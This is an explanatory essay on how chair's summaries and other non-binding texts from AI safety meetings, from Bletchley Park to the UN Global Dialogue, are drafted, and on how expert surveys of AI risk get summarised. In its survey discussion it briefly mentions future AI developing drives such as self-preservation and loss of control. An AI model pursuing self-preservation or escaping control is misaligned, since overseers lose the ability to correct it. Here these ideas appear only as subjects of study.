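# How non-binding summaries of AI safety debates are produced and how far they influence policy

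## What these summaries are and which debates they cover

Since 2023, governments, AI companies, researchers and campaign groups have met repeatedly to discuss how dangerous advanced AI might become and what to do about it. Although they disagree about much of this, their meetings tend to end with a published summary of the discussion, which is usually non-binding. People who did not attend rely on these summaries to learn who held which views.

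How far readers can rely on a summary depends on who wrote it and who agreed to it, and titles are a poor guide to either. The first AI Safety Summit is an example. The UK hosted it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The summit covered "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and produced four kinds of text.

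### Four texts from Bletchley Park

Governments agreed to only one of these documents, the Bletchley Declaration. On 1 November, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had joined it, including the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains the full text and a list of the countries. In it, the governments write as "we", affirm that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolve to cooperate on the risks. New Zealand was able to join in October 2024 because a declaration has parties, unlike a chair's summary.

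The UK government published summaries of eight roundtables the same day, each with a named chair. Two of the chairs held British government posts, two were ministers from Canada and Singapore, and four came from research institutes and non-profit bodies. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government page that collects the summaries, describes the points as "discussed with the Chairs", which leaves open who drafted them and whether a chair could remove a sentence. The UK said it was publishing the page as chair of the summit and not as government policy, although the government's website lists it as a "Policy paper".

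The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) followed a day later. The UK issued the ten-page document "in their capacity as Chair". Many sentences have "participants" as their subject, but nothing in the document indicates that participants agreed the wording. The UK also wrote that its overview of themes includes British priorities "beyond its role as Chair", but it did not consistently mark which points those are, so readers have to work out for themselves which points reflect the host's agenda and which reflect participants' views.

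Last, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement about a smaller session on 2 November. It lists eleven governments, counting the EU as one, and ten companies. China, which had joined the declaration the day before, is not on the list. The chair reported that governments "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in public capacity for testing AI models. In the Chair's Summary of the same session, the UK government wrote that countries had "committed" to state-led evaluation, a much stronger verb for what looks like the same undertaking.

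### Five forms of text

Only the declaration is a negotiated text, meaning that the parties bargained over its wording and agreed to it. The other forms are published without that agreement.

A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that a chair or co-chairs issue on their own authority. Examples include Bletchley's, Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), on a July 2025 meeting in Geneva, and the Co-Chairs' Summary of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Most chairs have a secretariat, the staff who organise the process, handle contributions and often write the first draft. The Secretary-General's office, the UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO share that role for the UN Dialogue, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

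A rapporteur's report is a record of a discussion, written by someone the organisers appoint. The Global Network Initiative's report on a 2026 event in Geneva is similar. Four groups talked there under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The organisers wrote that the groups "converged on a consistent diagnosis" that UN-style forums had given people a place to talk without showing how their input shaped the outcome. Drafters use "convergence" for views that seem to be moving together, which is a weaker claim than agreement. Outsiders cannot check even this weaker claim against named speakers, because the rule keeps speakers anonymous.

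In an expert assessment, scientists review the existing research and report how strong it is. The main one on AI safety is Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which involved over 100 experts and grew out of work commissioned at Bletchley. A statement of research priorities is narrower, since it lists the problems researchers think others should work on. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call their text "not a policy document", though they sort its priorities by policy area for funders and standards bodies.

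| Form | Who writes | Who approves the wording | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chair's staff or a secretariat | The chair | Nobody, apart from promises the chair makes for itself |
| Rapporteur's report | The rapporteur | The rapporteur, often with the organiser | Nobody |
| Expert assessment | A panel of scientists, with support staff | The scientists; in some processes governments also approve a short version | Nobody; the scientists answer for the evidence |
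| Statement of research priorities | Researchers, often with the meeting's organisers | The writing group | Nobody |
| Negotiated declaration | Government negotiators | Every government that joins | Those governments, politically |

Documents do not always fit a single category. The Bletchley roundtable summaries, for example, read like rapporteurs' notes but were published under the chairs' authority.

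### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

The table sorts texts by authority, whereas Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, sorts them by their function for policymakers. Producing evidence means evaluating models, gathering data on how people use them, and developing theory. Synthesising evidence means identifying which evidence is credible and presenting it in a form that a legislator's staff can use. Forming consensus means bringing experts to what he defines as scientific consensus, a general agreement that rests on accumulated evidence. Many institutions produce evidence and a few synthesise it, but when he wrote, he could find no established process for forming consensus on AI policy.

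Bommasani classes the International AI Safety Report as synthesis, which can report agreement where it already exists. He thinks it should not attempt more, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He rules out the summits because discussion there is not precise enough for scientific questions and national politics changes too sharply. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for action on the full spectrum of AI risk, but in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani instead proposes NeurIPS, the big annual machine-learning conference, which could set up a working group, open a track for policy papers and hold debates with opinion surveys before and after.

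Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that people who rank the risks differently can still agree on how to measure them, and that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too. He concedes a stronger objection from critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, who have argued that its search for agreement favours middling estimates and plays down extreme outcomes. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A text that reports only what everyone accepts will therefore contain the least about the catastrophic scenarios that led governments to call the Bletchley meeting.

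A chair's summary does none of Bommasani's three jobs. It collects positions rather than findings, and some of those positions come from ministers and firms with interests to protect. The word "consensus" can obscure this because it has both a diplomatic and a scientific meaning. In diplomacy, it means that a body adopts a text without formal objection, as the UN General Assembly did with the resolution that created the Global Dialogue. When the UK government's Chair's Summary reported "consensus" on the need for more proactive action, there was no text to adopt, and the claim rested on the chair's impression of the discussion rather than a review of evidence. Casper and colleagues use the word in its scientific sense. Bommasani's tests for scientific consensus are expertise, openness to any scientist who wants to take part, and freedom from outside pressure. A meeting that a government organised,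 with AI company staff among the contributors, meets the first test more easily than the other two.

### Catastrophe or present harm

Drafters have the most trouble summarizing disagreement over which risks should come first. At Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control reported that current models pose no existential risk, and that nobody has enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The roundtable on AI in society reported that systems already known pose "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The two groups used "existential" for quite different fears. In the Chair's Summary, the UK recorded "a range of views" and added, correctly, that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. This does not help anyone decide how to divide a budget between the two.

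Surveys give some evidence of how specialists divide. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and got 111 responses, about 10%. Of the respondents, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, and their answers fell into two camps. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

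In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A drafter could therefore write "most experts are concerned" or "nearly half of experts think the danger exaggerated", and neither sentence would be false. The overall figures also don't show how sharply groups differed. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

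Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. About 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, or knew only the name. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation is weak (−0.23) and suggestive at best. Participants' opinions also barely changed after they read short passages about AI safety, which counts against the view that the camps disagree because of missing information. The safety group had only about ten people, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

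O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a very different result from a much larger sample. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had published AI papers, and kept 4,260 responses. An open question asked what one thing worried respondents most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, then misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. This need not conflict with Field's 77%, because someone can think that researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about something else. The coding also affects the comparison, since the 3% excludes worries about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted as a separate category, at 4%.

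More recent surveys ask for probabilities, and the answers depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues warn that their volunteers may worry more than AI experts in general, and 79% of the volunteers came from Europe or North America.

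The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a much higher threshold for an AI-related catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In May and June 2026, its median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Readers can check a claim such as "experts consider an AI catastrophe likely" only if the drafter gives the threshold and the date.

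### Open models, access and binding rules

Participants also argue over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Casper and colleagues estimate that these trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Open models help researchers and let users adapt them to their needs, but users can also strip out the safeguards. At Bletchley, the roundtable on unpredictable advances noted that once a developer releases an open model with dangerous capabilities, nobody can withdraw it. The next day's Chair's Summary left out this point and described "a debate about open-source models", with particular risks on one side and innovation and transparency on the other.

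Access to AI divides richer and poorer countries more than it divides experts. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are in the United States and China. Before the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A summary that counts only governments' submissions will therefore rank priorities differently from one that counts all of them.

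Governments' positions also differed. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme. Access and safety do not always conflict. At Bletchley, some participants called access to data and computing power one of the most critical enablers of AI safety.

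The summaries also cover whether companies' voluntary promises are enough. According to the UK's account of Bletchley, "multiple participants" thought these promises would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One roundtable went further and raised greater restrictions on frontier development, "or potentially even a pause" in some of it. The Chair's Summary does not include a pause in its list of eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. Governments have since begun to use legal powers. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before the directive, the institute's expert panel had estimated a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

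### From Bletchley to New York

These arguments have taken place at summits and scientific meetings that individual countries host and, more recently, in a UN process open to every member state.

- **November 2023:** the UK holds the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **2024:** South Korea hosts the next summit, in Seoul.
- **2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the first full International AI Safety Report appears.
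- **April 2025:** Singapore convenes the scientific meeting behind the first Singapore Consensus.
- **August 2025:** the UN General Assembly creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325.
- **February 2026:** India holds the AI Impact Summit, a date that comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).
- **May 2026:** Singapore convenes its second scientific meeting.
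- **July 2026:** delegations from 163 countries attend the first UN Dialogue in Geneva, by the count on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.
- **September 2026:** the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, release their 18-page summary.
- **3–4 May 2027:** the second Dialogue meets in New York under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects them to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, a harder task than summing up a discussion.

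## Choosing the chair, the participants and the questions

Decisions about a meeting's mandate, chair, funding, invitations and questions settle much of what its summary can contain before the meeting opens. A drafter can report every speech accurately and still mislead readers about the wider debate, because the people who would have disagreed did not come or the programme left out their subject. This differs from skew, which is a systematic difference between what contributors said and what the summary reports. Readers can find skew by comparing the summary with the record of the meeting, but to find out which people and subjects were missing, they have to look at how the meeting was set up.

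### The mandate and the money

A government can call a meeting on its own, as the UK did for Bletchley and Singapore for its scientific exchanges. This is quick and allows a narrow subject, but it lets the host choose the guests. For example, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France, as host of the G7 summit in June 2026, took the unprecedented step of inviting executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies, who discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch.

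International agencies can also create forums. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 with the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce. Its 40-odd members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. A small body like this can get busy, powerful people to attend. But *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has no members from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety researcher who signed an open letter of protest, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear about harm from AI.

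The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, gave the UN Dialogue its mandate. No country can complain that the organisers left it out, but agreement among so many governments tends to produce a vague mandate. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* calls the founding resolution a "minimum common denominator" and notes that it excludes military uses of AI. A government that wants to avoid a subject can therefore bargain it out of the mandate before anyone drafts a summary. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, later complained that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. Speakers could still raise military uses, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, but no session covered the subject.

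Organisers who need their mandate renewed also have a reason to describe their first meeting as productive. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more meeting of the Dialogue.

Money for the meeting can come from the host, an international organisation's budget, or foundations and companies. A host that pays for everything needs no sponsors, but it will want a success to show for the expense. An organisation's own budget keeps the meeting from depending on any one donor, though it may not cover travel grants. Private donors can pay for people who could not otherwise come, but they can also favour people who agree with them. A donor may also influence the text just by lending staff to the secretariat that writes the first draft. Organisers can make such influence visible by publishing who paid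 for travel and whose staff they borrowed.

### What a chair controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006) sets out a theory of how chairs gain influence in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*. He argues that governments, which guard their authority closely, give a chair so much control because large negotiations often fail without one. Agendas become overcrowded, and alliances shift as delegates move from one aspect of an issue to another. Delegates also hide the least they would accept, because others would offer no more if they knew it. As a result, they can miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal. Governments therefore let the chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and speak for the group to outsiders.

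These tasks give the chair power in three ways. First, the chair decides the order of agenda items, how often the parties meet, who speaks and when, and what to announce as the result. Second, delegations tell the chair in confidence what they could and could not accept, so the chair knows the spread of positions better than any of them. Third, the chair often writes a single text for everyone to comment on, instead of letting the parties negotiate over competing proposals. There are usually several deals that all parties could accept, and a self-interested chair can write up the one closest to its own preference.

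In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg examined six cases under the German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish presidencies between 1999 and 2002. The presidency rotated among member states every six months, and the government holding it chaired the ministers' meetings. In each case Tallberg reconstructed the negotiation and asked whether it would have ended the same way with a different government in the chair. He concluded that presidencies steered results in their own favour.

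Most earlier writers had doubted this. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the EU Council's legal service, had called the presidency a responsibility without power. The sceptics argued that a presidency inherits most of its agenda and that other governments expect it to be neutral. Tallberg chose cases in which the presidency had strong and well-known views, because influence is easier to trace there. The cases are good evidence that a chair can move an outcome, but not of how often chairs try.

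Tallberg also sets out what holds chairs back. When a decision needs everyone's consent, the chair has to satisfy every party and so has less room than under majority voting. The method of choosing the chair matters too:

- **Rotation:** governments tolerate some self-interest because their own turn will come, and each turn is short.
- **Election:** governments can pick someone from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, or choose co-chairs who have reason to watch each other.
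- **An international official:** the chair is less likely to favour one government, but usually wants to advance the aims of the organisation that employs them.

Chairs are also limited informally by their need for the parties' trust. In a rival theory that Tallberg describes, chairs try to be impartial because they think it is right, and they lose that trust if they are not. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) found that negotiators in global climate talks let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate only when they trusted the chair to be competent and to act in good faith.

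Tallberg wrote about negotiations, but a chair's summary is not a negotiated text, so the decision rule does not limit what the chair can write. A chair can write that views were "converging" without any delegation's approval. The co-chair, the expectation of neutrality, and the risk that participants will protest in public or stay away next time still limit the chair. A chair also gains less from slanting a text that commits nobody.

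### How the UN set up its Dialogue

Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, meaning without a vote. The resolution provides for a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York (Digital Watch, *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2025).

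The resolution also fixed the themes. Paragraph 4 has seven items, which the United Nations grouped into four sessions after inviting comments:

| Session in Geneva | Items from paragraph 4 of the resolution |
|---|---|
| 1. AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models |
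| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) development of such systems; (d) compatibility of governance approaches |
| 4. Human rights | (e) respect for human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight |

Setting the themes in a resolution stops a chair from dropping one that a powerful government dislikes, but the list becomes outdated. If the chair writes a new agenda instead, it can keep up with the technology but is easier to steer. Organisers can also ask participants what to discuss, which favours groups with enough staff to reply.

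Although the themes were fixed, the organisers still chose how to order and group them. Safety is item (a) in the resolution but came third in Geneva, where it shared a session with the compatibility of national rules. The organisers put open models in the session on capacity, which encourages speakers to treat them as a question of access. Putting them in the safety session would have encouraged more discussion of misuse. A drafter who follows the programme's headings will repeat these choices in the summary.

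Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the order for a different reason. They think that putting opportunities and access ahead of safety and rights rests on the assumption that more AI is always desirable, and leaves little room to ask who profits from AI or whether it helps development projects at all. In the organisers' defence, the order was close to the priorities governments had given in the consultations, though further from those of most other groups. At an event the Global Network Initiative held just after the Dialogue, participants asked the organisers to be more open about how they shape the agenda and use contributions.

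The President of the General Assembly appointed the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Aneja and Gupta see the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move the forum away from the Western governments that usually dominate. The choice also fits Tallberg's advice, because neither country is home to a leading AI developer and each co-chair could watch the other.

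Small countries still have interests. Tanner and colleagues report that El Salvador joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, as a result of a summit in Washington less than two weeks before the Dialogue. The EU, to which Estonia belongs, joined at the same time. Readers would want a co-chair to disclose this sort of connection, although it is not evidence of bias.

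Each of the four sessions had two co-chairs, one from a government and one from outside government. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes their job as helping to design the session, guiding the exchange and keeping participation balanced. Governments had to put forward a head of state, a minister or someone of similar rank, and other organisations a senior representative. This requirement gave the sessions prestige but excluded mid-level officials, who often know the subject best.

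The four UN bodies that share the secretariat bring different expertise, and no single agency controls the draft. But they also have interests of their own. The ITU, for example, runs the AI for Good summit, which promotes uses of AI and took place in Geneva the same week.

### Who came to Geneva

Accounts differ on whether the US took part in the Dialogue. The day before its launch in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The US then stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan, which describes many international efforts as burdensome and open to Chinese influence. The US also called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" in a statement about military uses.

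The position had softened only slightly by the following summer. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw some value in cooperating on actual harms. In July, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke in Geneva about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Liu Bai (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, relayed a *Christian Science Monitor* report that the US had sent an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department, and that the UN's list of featured guests included no senior American official. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence" of the US, but also say it chose to remain "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. The second description is more accurate, because the US did take part, though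 without its top officials.

A count of countries hides how unevenly they hold power over AI. The UN's scientific panel put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75%, and China's at 15%. A drafter could truthfully report that most delegations wanted more international cooperation. But readers would be badly informed if the summary omitted that the US, which has most of this computing power, opposed global governance and sent nobody of cabinet rank.

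When one power does not send its top officials, others also have more influence. Linda Bonyo, founder of a Kenyan legal organisation, told the *Monitor* that online meetings used to take place in the East African afternoon so that Americans could join. Organisers now hold them in the morning, which suits participants in China.

Sources disagree even on how many people attended the Dialogue. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170. The larger figure may include people registered for the neighbouring events. A summary that gives attendance should state who was counted.

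Organisers can invite people by name, reserve places for particular groups or let anyone register. Invitations keep the discussion manageable but allow the host to leave out its critics. Reserved places protect weaker groups, provided the organisers pick organisations that really speak for them. Open registration favours people who can afford the trip and get a visa, even though it looks the fairest. Large companies and governments can also use it to send many delegates, and a drafter who measures support by counting speeches will then overestimate support for their views.

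In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions thanked the co-chairs in Geneva for their "careful stewardship" but objected that women and Indigenous Peoples, among others, were "insufficiently represented". They also wrote that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly.

The coalitions presented their practical complaints as requests for 2027. They asked the secretariat to help people get visas, especially those from developing countries, and to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list. They also wanted at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, fair representation of civil society among plenary speakers from developing countries, and a way to contribute for people who could not attend or did not get to speak. These requests suggest that some people struggled with visas and some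 speakers did not know whether they had a slot, but the coalitions gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how common either problem was.

Speaking slots affect the summary directly. According to a United Nations transcript, the organisers said at the first thematic session that speakers had to sign up beforehand and that the discussion would supply "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs' Summary. Anyone without a slot had to rely on the written submissions, where civil society was the largest group of contributors.

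### Counting the Singapore contributors

Readers can check who took part if the organisers publish names and employers, as they did for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The document lists 14 steering committee members and 94 other contributors. The table sorts them by the first employer listed for each person.

| Employer | Steering committee | Contributors | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 10 (71%) | 22 (23%) | 32 (30%) |
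| Non-profit organisation | 3 (21%) | 28 (30%) | 31 (29%) |
| Company | 0 | 19 (20%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 1 (7%) | 14 (15%) | 15 (14%) |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 11 (12%) | 11 (10%) |

The list doesn't give countries, so the next table uses the employer's headquarters. That is a rough guide, because many people work abroad or for an organisation with several offices.

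| Headquarters | People | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 24% |
| Singapore | 25 | 23% |
| China | 19 | 18% |
| Europe, including the UK | 13 | 12% |
| Canada, India, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates | 9 | 8% |
| International, missing or unclear | 16 | 15% |

Almost two thirds of the people listed work for organisations based in three countries. So do 12 of the 14 steering committee members, and the other two work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Nobody on the committee works for a European employer, and the full list includes no government or university from Africa or Latin America. However, American and Chinese institutions both have a substantial presence, which is unusual and was difficult to achieve even at Bletchley.

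Some of the shares depend on how organisations are classified. No company employee sits on the steering committee, but Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum does. The forum is a non-profit whose members are large AI developers, so his seat could reasonably be counted as an industry seat. The Shanghai AI Lab is listed in the table as a research institute, but it has state backing. Counting its five people as government participants would raise the government share from 14% to 19%.

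The list of people who did the writing and organising is more informative than the long list of contributors. Seven people coordinated the writing and seven formed the secretariat. Two did both, so there were twelve in all. Five of them work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, three for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and two for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. The other two are academics at Harvard and Cambridge. The three organisations that supplied ten of the twelve each also have a seat on the steering committee.

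None of this proves that the three organisations biased the text. A count of employers does not show what anyone argued, how much time they gave or whether they accepted the final wording. It also leaves out people who declined an invitation or never received one. People do not necessarily share their employer's views, and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind may agree more with an academic critic than with the company's lobbyists. There is also no agreed standard for a fair mix of participants, and a panel that mirrored the world's AI researchers would differ greatly from one that mirrored the world's population.

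Checking names can also show that the same people were involved in texts that seem independent. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Singapore steering committee, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel (United Nations, 2026). In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants saw views on AI risk converging across forums, partly because the Safety Report and the UN panel's report cover many of the same risks. Because Bengio helps lead both, agreement between those two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

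### The dispute over the EU's Code of Practice

Companies had more at stake in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because following it is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is a voluntary rulebook rather than a summary, but its chairs also had to turn comments from a large, divided group into one text. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024, then split into four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

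In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl alleged that the companies building the models had privileged access. Those companies could attend special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings where they could post questions and vote for other people's.

The Commission had announced the workshops before the drafting began, reasoning that model providers were the code's main audience and would have to apply it. It promised to share minutes with the other participants. This reasoning has some merit because developers know best how long a test takes or whether a safeguard is practical. But minutes do not put other participants on an equal footing, since a company that talks to a chair can learn what the chair is thinking and respond at once, while everyone else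 reads about it later.

In the first two drafts, from November and December 2024, the chairs included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. In the third, from March 2025, they moved it to a list of further risks that developers could consider. Under the final code, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

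The alleged corporate influence could explain the change, since industry groups had complained that the drafts went further than the AI Act. A more innocent explanation is that the chairs wanted to concentrate on dangers specific to the most capable models and left discrimination largely to other parts of the Act. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the workshop minutes and the dated written comments with the changes in each draft.

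## Collecting and counting the views

A drafter works from records of what people said and wrote. Speech has to be turned into notes or a transcript, and hundreds of written submissions have to be condensed into a manageable number of points. Both steps lose information. The final count also depends on whose views the organisers include and how much weight they give each one.

### Records of a meeting

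| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | Each speaker's exact words, in order | Tone, and anything people said away from the microphone |
| Summary record | Each speaker's main points, under their name | Exact wording, and often the conditions attached to a position |
| Rapporteur's notes | The main arguments and how the room reacted | Whatever the rapporteur missed or thought unimportant |
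| Notes under the Chatham House Rule | Candid points that people would not make in public | Who made them |

An accurate verbatim transcript is the best source for settling what someone said. The UN used speech recognition software to transcribe the Geneva Dialogue and warns that the results are not official records. The transcript of the session on opportunities gives the name of Estonia's president, Alar Karis, as "Alaa Kariis". In a passage about personal data, he appears to say "We don't belong to government", though the context makes clear that he meant the data. The transcript of the opening, the UN's *Setting the Scene*, gives the number of written contributions as "over 50 1,600". A drafter who relies on such a transcript needs to check important passages against the recording.

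Summary records are shorter and easier to use, but they tend to leave out the conditions speakers attach to their views. If a minister says her government would accept binding rules if poorer countries had longer to comply, a summary record may say only that she supports binding rules. A rapporteur may leave out the same details because they have to condense what people say while the discussion is still going on. Organisers can reduce this risk by appointing two note-takers who compare notes the same day, or by letting speakers check what the notes attribute to them.

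The Chatham House Rule forbids people from revealing speakers' names or affiliations, or who else took part. This lets a company's employee admit that one of its safety tests is weak, but it also prevents readers from judging whether a speaker had something to gain. Tanner and colleagues, whose July 2026 discussion took place under the Rule, report that "more than one participant" saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. That would be stronger evidence if the participants came from those governments than if they worked for think tanks in Washington.

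Organisers can describe the audience as a whole without breaking the Rule. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) divides the 180 people at its Geneva event into 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. Governments and companies made up only a fifth of attendees on the day the breakout groups "converged". These figures cover the whole event, so readers cannot tell from them who joined those groups.

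### Coding written submissions

Written submissions preserve contributors' exact words, but nobody can remember everything in 1,500 of them. Researchers therefore code the texts, labelling each point so that they can count how many contributors made it. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka did this in *The People Have Spoken* for responses to the White House's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan, combining their own reading with language-processing software. Language models can now do much of the coding, though they also make errors. The steps below are for human coders.

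Coders begin by dividing each submission into single points, which is difficult when one passage contains several. *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (Bryson, 2026) lists three markers of a successful Dialogue. The first is putting human accountability for AI and control over it at the top of the agenda. The second is stating clearly that AI is a designed artefact, and usually a product, so that due diligence and legal liability apply. The third contains at least two points, because it rejects the idea that AI itself is an existential threat and also asks for enough investment in the capacity to regulate it. A coder who labelled the whole third marker "existential risk" would lose the request for investment and hide that Bryson raised the risk in order to dismiss it. Coders therefore need to record a contributor's position as well as the subject.

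**Writing the code book.** The code book defines each label, with examples of what does and does not belong under it. These examples matter for a term like "red lines", which can refer to different bans. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks for agreed red lines around uses of AI that endanger human rights, democracy or society's well-being. PNAI (2026), the Internet Governance Forum's policy network on AI, wants red lines to cover harmful practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. When Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, and its partners surveyed 44 civil society organisations, the most popular proposals included legally binding red lines for "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems". That could mean banning a system because nobody can control it, whatever its purpose. If all three positions had the same label, a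 drafter would report wide agreement on red lines among people who want to ban different things.

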